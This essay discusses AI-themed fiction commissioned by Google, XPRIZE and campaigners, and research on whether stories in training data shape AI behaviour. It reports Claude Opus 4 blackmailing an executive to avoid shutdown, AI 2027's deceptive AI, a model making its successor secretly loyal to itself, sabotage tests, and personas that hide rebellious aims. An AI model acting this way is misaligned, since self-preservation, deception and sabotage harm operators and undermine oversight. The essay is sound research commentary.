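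Google asked film-makers for "emotional and ethical dilemmas", which allows for more than good news. Michael Keaton directed and stars in the first film, *Sweetwater*, about a dead celebrity's son who visits his childhood home and meets a holographic AI version of his mother. The second, *Lucid*, is about a couple who risk everything on a device for sharing dreams.

Other statements are more explicit about what Google hopes to change. Newcombe reports in *Google Is Getting Into the Movie Business to Produce Pro-Tech Propaganda* that Mira Lane, the Google vice president who has spoken for the programme, says on LinkedIn that her work is about how the company can "combat a deluge of dystopian narratives". Film Stories' *Google launches ‘AI on screen’ initiative* quotes a Los Angeles Times description of the aim as showing AI "in a less nightmarish light".

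Google's *AI on Screen premiere* reports a screening in New York, a discussion with Keaton and his son, who wrote the script, and plans for film festivals. Google has not published anything about whether viewers' opinions of AI changed afterwards.

### The prize for optimistic science fiction

The Future Vision XPRIZE is larger and more openly one-sided. Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE Foundation to run prize competitions for inventors, launched it in March 2026 because he was tired of films like *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. "I challenge you to talk about one positive movie about technology," he told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers who portray AI*. *Robot and Frank* would be a reasonable answer, as would several *Star Trek* films, since Diamandis holds up the series as his model.

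Entrants to XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* competition submitted a three-minute film or trailer with a written outline of a feature. The organisers required "compelling, hopeful visions of humanity's technology-enabled future" and allowed any production method, including AI. Google joined as creative technology partner and mentioned its AI film-making tool, Flow, in its call for entries.

The Future Vision XPRIZE drew more than 2,500 entries. The winner, announced in Los Angeles on 25 September 2026, was *The Gifted*, by an independent film-maker who works under the name Jeff Synthesized. He received $100,000 and a $2.5 million equity investment towards a feature film (Mega, 2026, *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE*). Four runners-up received $100,000 each.

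In *The Gifted*, an 11-year-old boy rebuilds his dead mother from her texts, voice and diary. What he creates spreads across the town's networks and "quietly cares for his entire community", according to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026). This is an odd picture of a good future, since many AI safety researchers would call it a loss of control. A system that a child built at home has got into other people's computers, apparently without anyone's approval, and the outcome is happy because the machine happens to be kind.

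So far, the sponsors have a large number of entries and a trailer to show. A feature film could still reach a big audience, but it hasn't been made yet. Smaller funders are trying the same approach with shorter forms. In 2026, Existential Hope, a project that promotes positive visions of the future, offered $10,000 for the best meme, short video or other brief piece about a hopeful and possible future.

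### *Slaughterbots* in Geneva

The best-known commissioned warning is *Slaughterbots*, a film less than eight minutes long. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, made it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The film opens with a salesman on a stage showing off a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the technology already exists in separate pieces and that there is still time to stop it.

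Campaigners showed the film at the United Nations in Geneva in November 2017, during the first formal meeting of a group of government experts on autonomous weapons. Millions of people watched it online.

But diplomats had been discussing these weapons in Geneva since 2014, so the film did not put them on the agenda. The talks also run by consensus, so a few countries can block a treaty however many delegates a film persuades. The governments agreed on guiding principles in 2019 but still had no treaty eight years after the screening. No public record from the talks seems to tie a country's position to the film.

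The film *Slaughterbots* started a useful argument because it laid out its scenario step by step, so each side had to say which step it doubted. Paul Scharre, a former US defence official who had worked on autonomous weapons policy, objected in *IEEE Spectrum* that the plot depended on governments mass-producing the film's killer drones, terrorists getting hold of them and nobody having a good defence. Stuart Russell and three colleagues replied in the same magazine that armed forces were already developing similar weapons and that the defences were unproven.

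### *AI 2027* and its readers

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about the arrival of AI far more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four others for his own non-profit, the AI Futures Project, without an outside commission. The story followed about 25 role-playing exercises in which people acted out a crisis over such AI.

In "AI 2027", a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research while China races to catch up. By late 2027 the company has evidence that its best system is deceiving it. The reader then chooses between two endings. If the company keeps racing, the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. If it slows down and rebuilds the system so that people can read its reasoning, humans survive, but a small committee ends up with extraordinary power.

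The most important known reader of *AI 2027* is the American vice president, JD Vance, who told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI was getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Two months later the administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*.

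In *AI 2027*, a race with China leads to disaster, so Vance seems to have taken the opposite lesson from the one intended, or at least to have found nothing in the scenario that outweighed his existing view. Reagan had similarly concluded, after watching *The Day After*, that America needed a deterrent. The interview is good evidence that the scenario reached the top of the government, but not that it changed policy.

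Kokotajlo and his co-authors have changed their forecasts several times. His median estimate was already 2028 when AI 2027 came out. By the end of 2025 the team had moved its main forecasts to around 2030 or later, and in spring 2026 it brought them forward because progress had been faster than expected. Revising in public is good forecasting practice, but it is awkward for a story with a year in its title, since most people who read it in 2025 will not have followed the revisions.

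### Why commission stories at all

One argument for commissioning new stories is that existing ones are skewed toward disaster. A thriller needs something to go wrong, so a viewer who knows AI only from films has seen many more rebellions than successful hospital systems. This argument fits well with the example of the Hungarian students who could describe a terrible future in detail but a good one only vaguely.

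Whether the skew does harm is less certain. In the American survey from 2020, people who watched more science fiction were no more hostile to AI. Even less evidence supports the stronger claim that gloomy stories hold back technology itself. *Sci-Fi and Innovation* (Farber, 2018) excerpts an essay in which Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, mocks this claim as the "lack-of-positive-futures hypothesis". He illustrates it with a conference at which the novelist Neal Stephenson complained that America no longer got big things done. Michael Crow, the president of Arizona State University, told him that writers had been the ones "slacking off". That exchange led to the university's Center for Science and the Imagination.

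The centre now makes the more modest claim that a concrete story gives people something to discuss. *Seven science fictional affordances for technology assessment* (Eschrich, Finn and Wylie, 2026) describes how the centre puts novelists, artists and technical experts into small teams to write about one technology. US government bodies, including NASA and the Department of Energy, have paid for books on space travel, solar power and nuclear waste.

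In "Under the Grid", a story in one of the solar books, Detroit has built scaffolding for a solar roof over the city, and each owner must generate power in the space above their property. A sick woman uses hers to shelter migrating birds, and her homeowners' association threatens to evict her. Someone planning a real solar project could read the story and ask who would settle such a dispute, a question an engineering study might never cover.

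Eschrich and colleagues, describing their own programme, say that their article does not assess whether the approach works and that they make no claims about its effects on readers or policy. After more than a decade of commissions, the case for this method therefore still depends on its plausibility.

### Sponsors and the endings they pay for

People who pay for a story are likely to want a flattering one, and the XPRIZE shows how they can get one without editing any scripts. The rules called for hopeful stories, so writers who wanted to warn about AI had little reason to enter. Of the five judges Mega names, Mira Lane works for Google, a partner in the prize, and another works for Salesforce, the prize's presenting sponsor. A third, Rod Roddenberry, is one of the prize's donors. After complaints about the judging and some of the videos, XPRIZE removed from its playlist entries that did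 not fit its values. It said it had not been directly involved in judging until then and would take an active part in the final phases.

Sponsors can reply that the stories they fund are not always flattering. NASA paid for a book that includes "Vanguard 2.0", a story about a technician who clears space debris for a possibly sinister billionaire. "Under the Grid", which the National Science Foundation supported, ends with the woman and her daughter losing the community's vote. *Sweetwater* does not sound much like an advertisement either.

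The reply is stronger for the public agencies than for Google, because NASA doesn't sell anything to an anthology's readers, whereas Google sells AI. Campaigners have interests too, and the Future of Life Institute is unlikely to fund a film that shows armed drones doing good. Sponsors who can't be neutral can still make their involvement visible. Google fell somewhat short of this in 2024, when 100 Zeros, its film venture with Range, put money into marketing the horror film *Cuckoo*. Newcombe reports that the venture's logo appeared in the opening credits but that Google sought no publicity for the spending.

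### When a story passes for evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, described a second problem in a 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence. People discussing real AI brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as though the films were past cases. Screenwriters choose events that make a good plot, so a film's events are not evidence of what is likely. Yudkowsky thought that people who knew this could still be misled, because they start from the film and adjust too little.

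He also pointed out that a story can't express a probability distribution. It has to choose one path, and a date is the simplest example. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of passing some milestone in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, and the remaining 55% to later years or never. The most likely single year is 2027, and a storyteller could honestly choose it. But the chance that the milestone comes by the end of 2028 is only

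10% + 20% + 15% = 45%

and the chance that the story has the wrong year is 80%. The figures are invented, but Kokotajlo was in much the same position, with a story set in 2027 and a median a year later.

His team addressed this by publishing forecasts and research notes alongside the story so that sceptical readers could look up the assumptions and attack them, and several did. This works well for readers who open the notes. But a vice president who has one free evening will probably read only the story, and the team wrote it as a story because they knew that.

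### Builders who miss the warning

Engineers may also build the thing a story warned them about. Sam Altman celebrated a talking assistant by quoting the title of *Her*, a film in which the assistant leaves its user heartbroken. Facebook named its new business after Stephenson's metaverse, which was a refuge from a miserable, fragmented America. Stephenson, who was one of the XPRIZE judges, knows better than most writers how little control authors have over how engineers use their stories.

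Nonfiction warnings about AI can also draw people to it. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, because he had interested so many people in it and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent. Still, anyone who argues convincingly that a machine could take over the world is also saying that it would be very powerful, and some listeners will pay attention only to the power.

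Diamandis could fairly argue that engineers' copying of fiction is a reason to commission optimistic stories, but this works only if the design in the story includes whatever makes its future good. An engineer could copy the program in *The Gifted*, which imitates a dead parent and spreads through a network, but nothing in the script shows how to make it kind. A commissioner who wanted a safer model to copy could ask for a plot in which people test the machine, find a fault and switch it off. Making that exciting would take a skilled writer, though Heinlein kept singing cowboys out of a film about a Moon flight and it was still a hit.

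### Too few futures

A well-known story can make people overlook other possible futures. *AI 2027* has one leading company, one foreign rival and two endings, and people who debate AI policy with it in mind can easily end up asking only whether to race or slow down. They may forget to ask what happens if AI spreads gradually through thousands of firms, or if governments agree on limits before a crisis.

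A competition open to the whole world can still produce less variety than its organisers hoped. *Sweetwater* and *The Gifted* came from separate programmes, both backed by Google and Range, and each is about a son and an AI copy of his dead mother. Grief is a good subject for a film, but it has little to do with who should control powerful AI systems or what to do about lost jobs.

The obvious remedy is to commission many stories that disagree. Eschrich and colleagues insist on this, and for one of the solar books they had four teams each imagine a different American city. France's Red Team Défense also published stories about several unrelated threats. But Eschrich and colleagues admit that their contributors, usually 15 to 30 people per project, tend to be richer than average and to come from universities and other high-status institutions, so even a varied collection leaves out many people's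 ideas of the future.

Sponsoring a variety of stories also means that each one gets less attention. Far more people will have heard of *AI 2027* than of any story in an anthology about solar power, and a sponsor with $2.5 million can make one modest feature film or many short stories that hardly anyone reads. The choice is easier for people who write stories for training AI models, because a model can be trained on all of them.

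## Stories as training data for AI models

A story can affect an AI system without any person reading it first, because companies train language models on text that includes novels, film summaries and arguments about both.

A developer begins by training a model to predict the next piece of text in many millions of documents, a stage called pretraining. To predict how a thriller continues, the model has to learn how the characters tend to behave, and some of these characters are computers that turn on their makers. In post-training, the developer trains the model on conversations and tasks so that it acts as a helpful assistant. But post-training can't cover every situation, and in one it missed, the model may do what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do.

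In March 2025, AI safety researcher Alex Turner described the worrying version of this idea as self-fulfilling misalignment. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* defines it as a situation in which AI systems trained on descriptions of misbehaving AI come to misbehave.

One way to picture the mechanism is as a weighted choice between characters. Suppose a prompt looks like the opening of a thriller. The model gives 30% weight to a rebellious computer, which resorts to blackmail 90% of the time, and 70% to a loyal assistant, which does so 2% of the time. On these invented figures, the chance of blackmail is

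0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.02 ≈ 28%

If training on better-behaved characters cut the rebel's weight to 10%, the chance of blackmail would fall to about 11%, even if none of the new stories mentioned it.

### Four models trained on different text

Researchers can control which stories an AI model is trained on, but not which science fiction rocket engineers grow up with. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data. Their evidence therefore falls into the strongest category, comparisons of cases with and without the stories.

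Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which is small by current standards. Each was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material. One model got this text unchanged. For another, the team filtered out most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the documents. Two more got the unfiltered text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI acted harmfully in one model's invented documents and did the right thing in the other's.

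The team tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the questions from blog posts, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model is asked to design its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the harmful action.

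The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The team wrote none for the other 1,503 questions, to see whether any effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Text about AI | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main, after post-training | Held-out, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
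| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Ordinary, plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The figures after post-training come from tests in which the prompt told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out questions. The bad examples raised the rate by six percentage points on the main questions but did not raise it on the held-out ones. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing discussion of AI. With both changes, the rate after post-training was 7%, against 9% for good examples alone, so a developer who adds good examples would gain little by also filtering out discussion of AI.

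The model trained on bad examples chose the harmful answer no more often than random guessing would, which is 50% of the time on questions with two answers. It had lost the ordinary model's weak preference for the safe action. A model that always picked the first answer would also score 50%, because the team asked every question in both orders and averaged the results. The ordinary model favored one position more than the others did, so part of its gap with the filtered model may come from this bias rather than from what it learned about how AI behaves.

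However, bad examples can push the rate on the main questions well above 50%. The rate reached 67% when the team added them only in the last tenth of training, and 74% when it added them at the very end.

### Bad examples and post-training

After post-training, the model trained throughout on text about bad AI now had a misalignment rate of 21%, well below the ordinary model's 34%. This was the strangest result, because that model should have been the worst of the four if such text simply produced bad AI.

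Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes the behaviour easier for post-training to target. Other researchers had found something similar with toxic text. A model that has seen many examples of deception may have a clearer internal category for it, making it easier for post-training to teach the model not to deceive. This is plausible, but the team did not test it and says it still cannot clearly explain several of its results.

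Timing seems to matter a great deal. The models that got their bad examples late still had rates of 42% or 43% after the same post-training, worse than the ordinary model. Novels about murderous computers are scattered throughout the pretraining text, which is more like the condition in which bad examples did no lasting harm. But the filtered model still did somewhat better than the ordinary one after post-training, so the natural mixture of writing about AI may do a little damage.

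The team trained only one model for each condition, so its error bars show how much the results vary with the wording of the prompt, but not how much they would vary if it trained the same model again. A difference of 36 points is very unlikely to come from chance variation in training, but one of six points might. The models trained on good examples also scored two to four points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

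### Anthropic's blackmail test

Anthropic came to the same question because its own models had behaved badly. In one test, Claude Opus 4 monitors email at a fictional company and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Anthropic's short account of the research, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

The longer account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), attributes the blackmail mostly to post-training failing to prevent it, rather than accidentally encouraging it. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time was ordinary chat, whereas in the test the model worked alone and could send emails. The researchers think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

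In one experiment, which used a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Post-training had apparently taught the model more about how Claude behaves than about how AI in general behaves.

The researchers went further and wrote that the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories". To test whether better stories would help, they took a model that had not been through post-training and gave it Claude's constitution, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have. They then prompted the model to write fiction about superintelligent AI that lives by the document. The stories were not written around blackmail or the other test scenarios.

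The researchers trained another such model on 14 million tokens of these stories, roughly the length of a hundred long novels, and then on a small set of ordinary chats. They trained a comparison model on only the chats. According to IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil*, the stories cut the rate of sabotage in the cancer research scenario from over 65% to around 45%.

Training on a bigger collection, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The documents imitated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Anthropic had pretrained the models used in these experiments before it published the blackmail test, so they could not have learned the right answer from text about the test.

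It is hard to say how much of the larger fall came from the fiction. The best clue is an experiment with about 12,000 stories in which characters show good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. But this also added about 30 million training tokens, and Kutasov and colleagues found that larger collections generally worked better. They are unsure whether the psychological theme mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have done as well.

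### Stories compared with ethical advice

Anthropic got its most efficient result without fiction about AI. The researchers started from the finished Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three scenarios: blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the responses also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%, and with a larger set of such responses it fell to about 1%.

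Researchers then tried training on conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more freely without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold and suggests ways to speed up decisions while keeping people involved. Training on three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the test.

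The fall from 22% to 1% with advice was proportionally larger than the fall from 65% to 19% with stories, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable. The advice experiment used a finished model that had already been through safety training, while the story experiment used an unfinished one. The advice figures also average three scenarios, while the story figures cover only blackmail. Still, if a developer could train on only a few million tokens, this evidence would favour advice over fiction.

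The quality of the writing made a large difference. In the last step of making the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison of well-written and badly written stories.

Anthropic says no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this test. This is weak evidence of good character for Haiku 4.5 itself, because the company had trained it on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the broader material.

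### Five thousand novels about helpful machines

Some people had already begun to write for models on a large scale. Aaron Silverbook, who runs Hyperstition AI, used language models to generate 5,000 novels with well-behaved AI characters and released them for anyone to train on. One retells *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion "who doesn't turn evil in the third act". The project is named after hyperstition, the idea that describing something can help bring it about.

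Silverbook borrowed plots because models were poor at ending stories they had invented. He got about 2,000 plot outlines by asking chatbots to summarise popular older fiction, and took the rest from an existing collection of plot summaries. He also had the models work three random storytelling conventions into each book. He describes some of the results as "nearly enjoyable to read".

Silverbook's next project was a collection of stories about a benevolent being that loves humanity and follows Anthropic's constitution under pressure. The being's name is a symbol that appears nowhere else in the training data, so it has no association with fictional villains. Researchers could train a model on the stories and then tell the model it was one of these beings. Silverbook wrote that he didn't really expect this to work but that it was cheap enough to try.

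Tice and colleagues tested both kinds of fiction and reported negative results. They used 5,219 long works of classic fiction rewritten to include a good AI, about 881 million tokens, and 28,872 shorter stories about the being with the new name. Both did much worse than the team's own documents about aligned AI. The stories about the new being did lower the misalignment rate compared with the ordinary model when the prompt told the model to act as that being. But the team had also filtered discussion of AI out of the rest of that model's training text, which lowers the rate by itself, so the stories may account for only part of the reduction.

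Density is one likely reason. The average length of the rewritten classics was

881 million tokens ÷ 5,219 works ≈ 169,000 tokens

while the team's own documents averaged fewer than 1,000 tokens and dealt almost entirely with what an AI did and why. A novel spends most of its length on scenery, other characters and plot. A human reader needs these things to care about the ending, but for this kind of training they may be mostly padding.

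The comparison is unfair to the novels in one respect, because the team wrote its documents around the situations in its test. A story about a helpful companion on a Mississippi raft gives a small model little guidance about whether to deceive its developers. Anthropic's stories did help, perhaps because they were about superintelligent AI and the models were more capable. Together, the results suggest that fiction can influence a model, but that writers who want this effect should show the AI's decisions and reasons explicitly and often.

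### Why this evidence does not convict science fiction

Neither study tested published science fiction separately from other writing about AI. Tice and colleagues used a keyword filter that removed any document mentioning HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but also any mentioning OpenAI or "transformer", a common design for language models. The filter also removed a news story about a public meeting on military ethics and a podcast transcript that was partly about a free networking course. Technical terms triggered it most often. When the filtered model did better than the ordinary one, the improvement could have come from removing novels, safety research, news or something else.

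The invented documents have the same problem, since they included imitation research papers, news articles and lectures as well as passages of science fiction and film plots. Researchers at Anthropic showed that adding good stories helps, but this does not show that bad stories caused the harm.

A more direct experiment would train one model on everything except fiction about dangerous AI, and another on everything except non-fiction about it. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models at about $35,000, so the pair would cost roughly $70,000. Sorting the documents accurately would probably be harder than funding the training, because reviews, fan discussions and jokes about *The Terminator* don't fit clearly into either category.

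The tests are also artificial. A multiple-choice answer shows which action a small model rates as more likely for an AI assistant, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do with real tools over several hours. Anthropic's scenarios let the model act, but they put emails about a secret affair and an approaching shutdown in the same inbox, which resembles a thriller plot more than ordinary office life.

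### Later training can undo the effect

A developer who uses stories this way needs their influence to last through later training, but findings conflict on whether it does. Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a small Claude model further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, and the versions that had started with the constitutional documents still did better than the others afterwards. In a related Anthropic study, models that trained on documents about their intended values before seeing examples of good behaviour did better than models that saw only the examples. This held with both 1,250 and 80,000 examples.

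Independent researchers have found the effect much more fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules. They then gave it 8,192 practice assignments in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. When the fair crew was later not the cheapest, the model still chose it 90% of the time. But when they changed just 164 of those practice assignments to favour the cheapest crew over the fair one, the figure fell to 13%.

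In conversation, the altered model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only talked to it would have missed the change. In another experiment, a model trained to reason before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues also report that in OpenAI's tests, such effects tended to disappear during training in reasoning.

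*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) probably contains the most worrying finding for people who commission hopeful stories. Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that presented cheating on tasks as acceptable, hoping that a model which later learned to cheat would not become worse in other ways. The models described cheating favourably but still became broadly misaligned. They conclude that training on documents can create new associations fairly predictably but does not easily replace old ones. Fiction has associated AI with rebellion for a century. Inventing a being with a new name, as Silverbook did, is a sensible way round this problem, though the first results were poor.

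In Tice and colleagues' study, good examples in pretraining didn't protect models from a similar failure either. After further training on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all the models, including the one pretrained on examples of aligned AI, began to give alarming answers on unrelated subjects.

### An explanation that suits the laboratory

When Anthropic announced its research on social media in May 2026, it said it believed the source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The press simplified this further, as in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026).

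In *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, published on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, Lermen (2026) argued that the research did not establish this cause and pointed out that ethical advice had worked better than stories. In the discussion that followed, he offered two other explanations that fit the same results. The model may have copied the many stories in which one human blackmails another, casting itself as an employee about to lose his job, or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, training on a large number of good stories could have suppressed the problem.

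Lermen also thinks the explanation is suspiciously convenient for an AI company, because it moves responsibility from the people who build the systems to those who write about the dangers, including critics like him. Novelists did not know that anyone would train a machine on their books. He argues that even if such stories did make AI dangerous, the company that knowingly trained a powerful system on them would still be to blame.

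Others on the forum defended Anthropic. One replied that the cause of a problem and its best remedy can differ, so the success of ethical advice is weak evidence of where the blackmail came from. The experiments with good stories show that expectations from pretraining affect behaviour even after some later training, which makes the hypothesis more likely. Another commenter thought the research was about making the models behave better, not about blaming people for discussing misaligned AI. Both sides have a point, but they are partly defending different claims. There is good evidence that pretraining matters, but little evidence that the stories about evil AI, which Anthropic's statement was about, were the part that mattered.

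The disagreement over future systems goes deeper. Lermen accepts that role-playing probably explains some misbehaviour today, and he would weakly favour leaving the most deranged fictional computers out of the training data. But he thinks a system much more capable than people would not need to get ideas from fiction. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, and a good planner could work this out. It could also learn it from history, such as the Spanish conquest of the Americas, which nobody proposes to remove from the training data.

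This argument is convincing about methods but leaves open where the system's goals come from. Intelligence alone does not determine those goals, so developers need some way to influence them. Training the system on descriptions of a good character is one of the few ways they have. Lermen answers that a character is too unstable to rely on, because pretraining teaches a model to imitate millions of characters and users already get models to abandon the one their developers chose. *Shallow Beliefs* and the experiment with the trading clerks give this worry some support.

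*I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, another post on the forum, adds a danger specific to artificial superintelligence. A model might learn to play a character who has rebellious impulses but suppresses them because people are in charge. It could behave well in every test, then stop once it concluded that it no longer had to care what people thought. Kutasov and colleagues chose fiction partly because a narrator can reveal why a character behaves well, but it is much harder to check whether a model trained on the story has acquired the same reasons.
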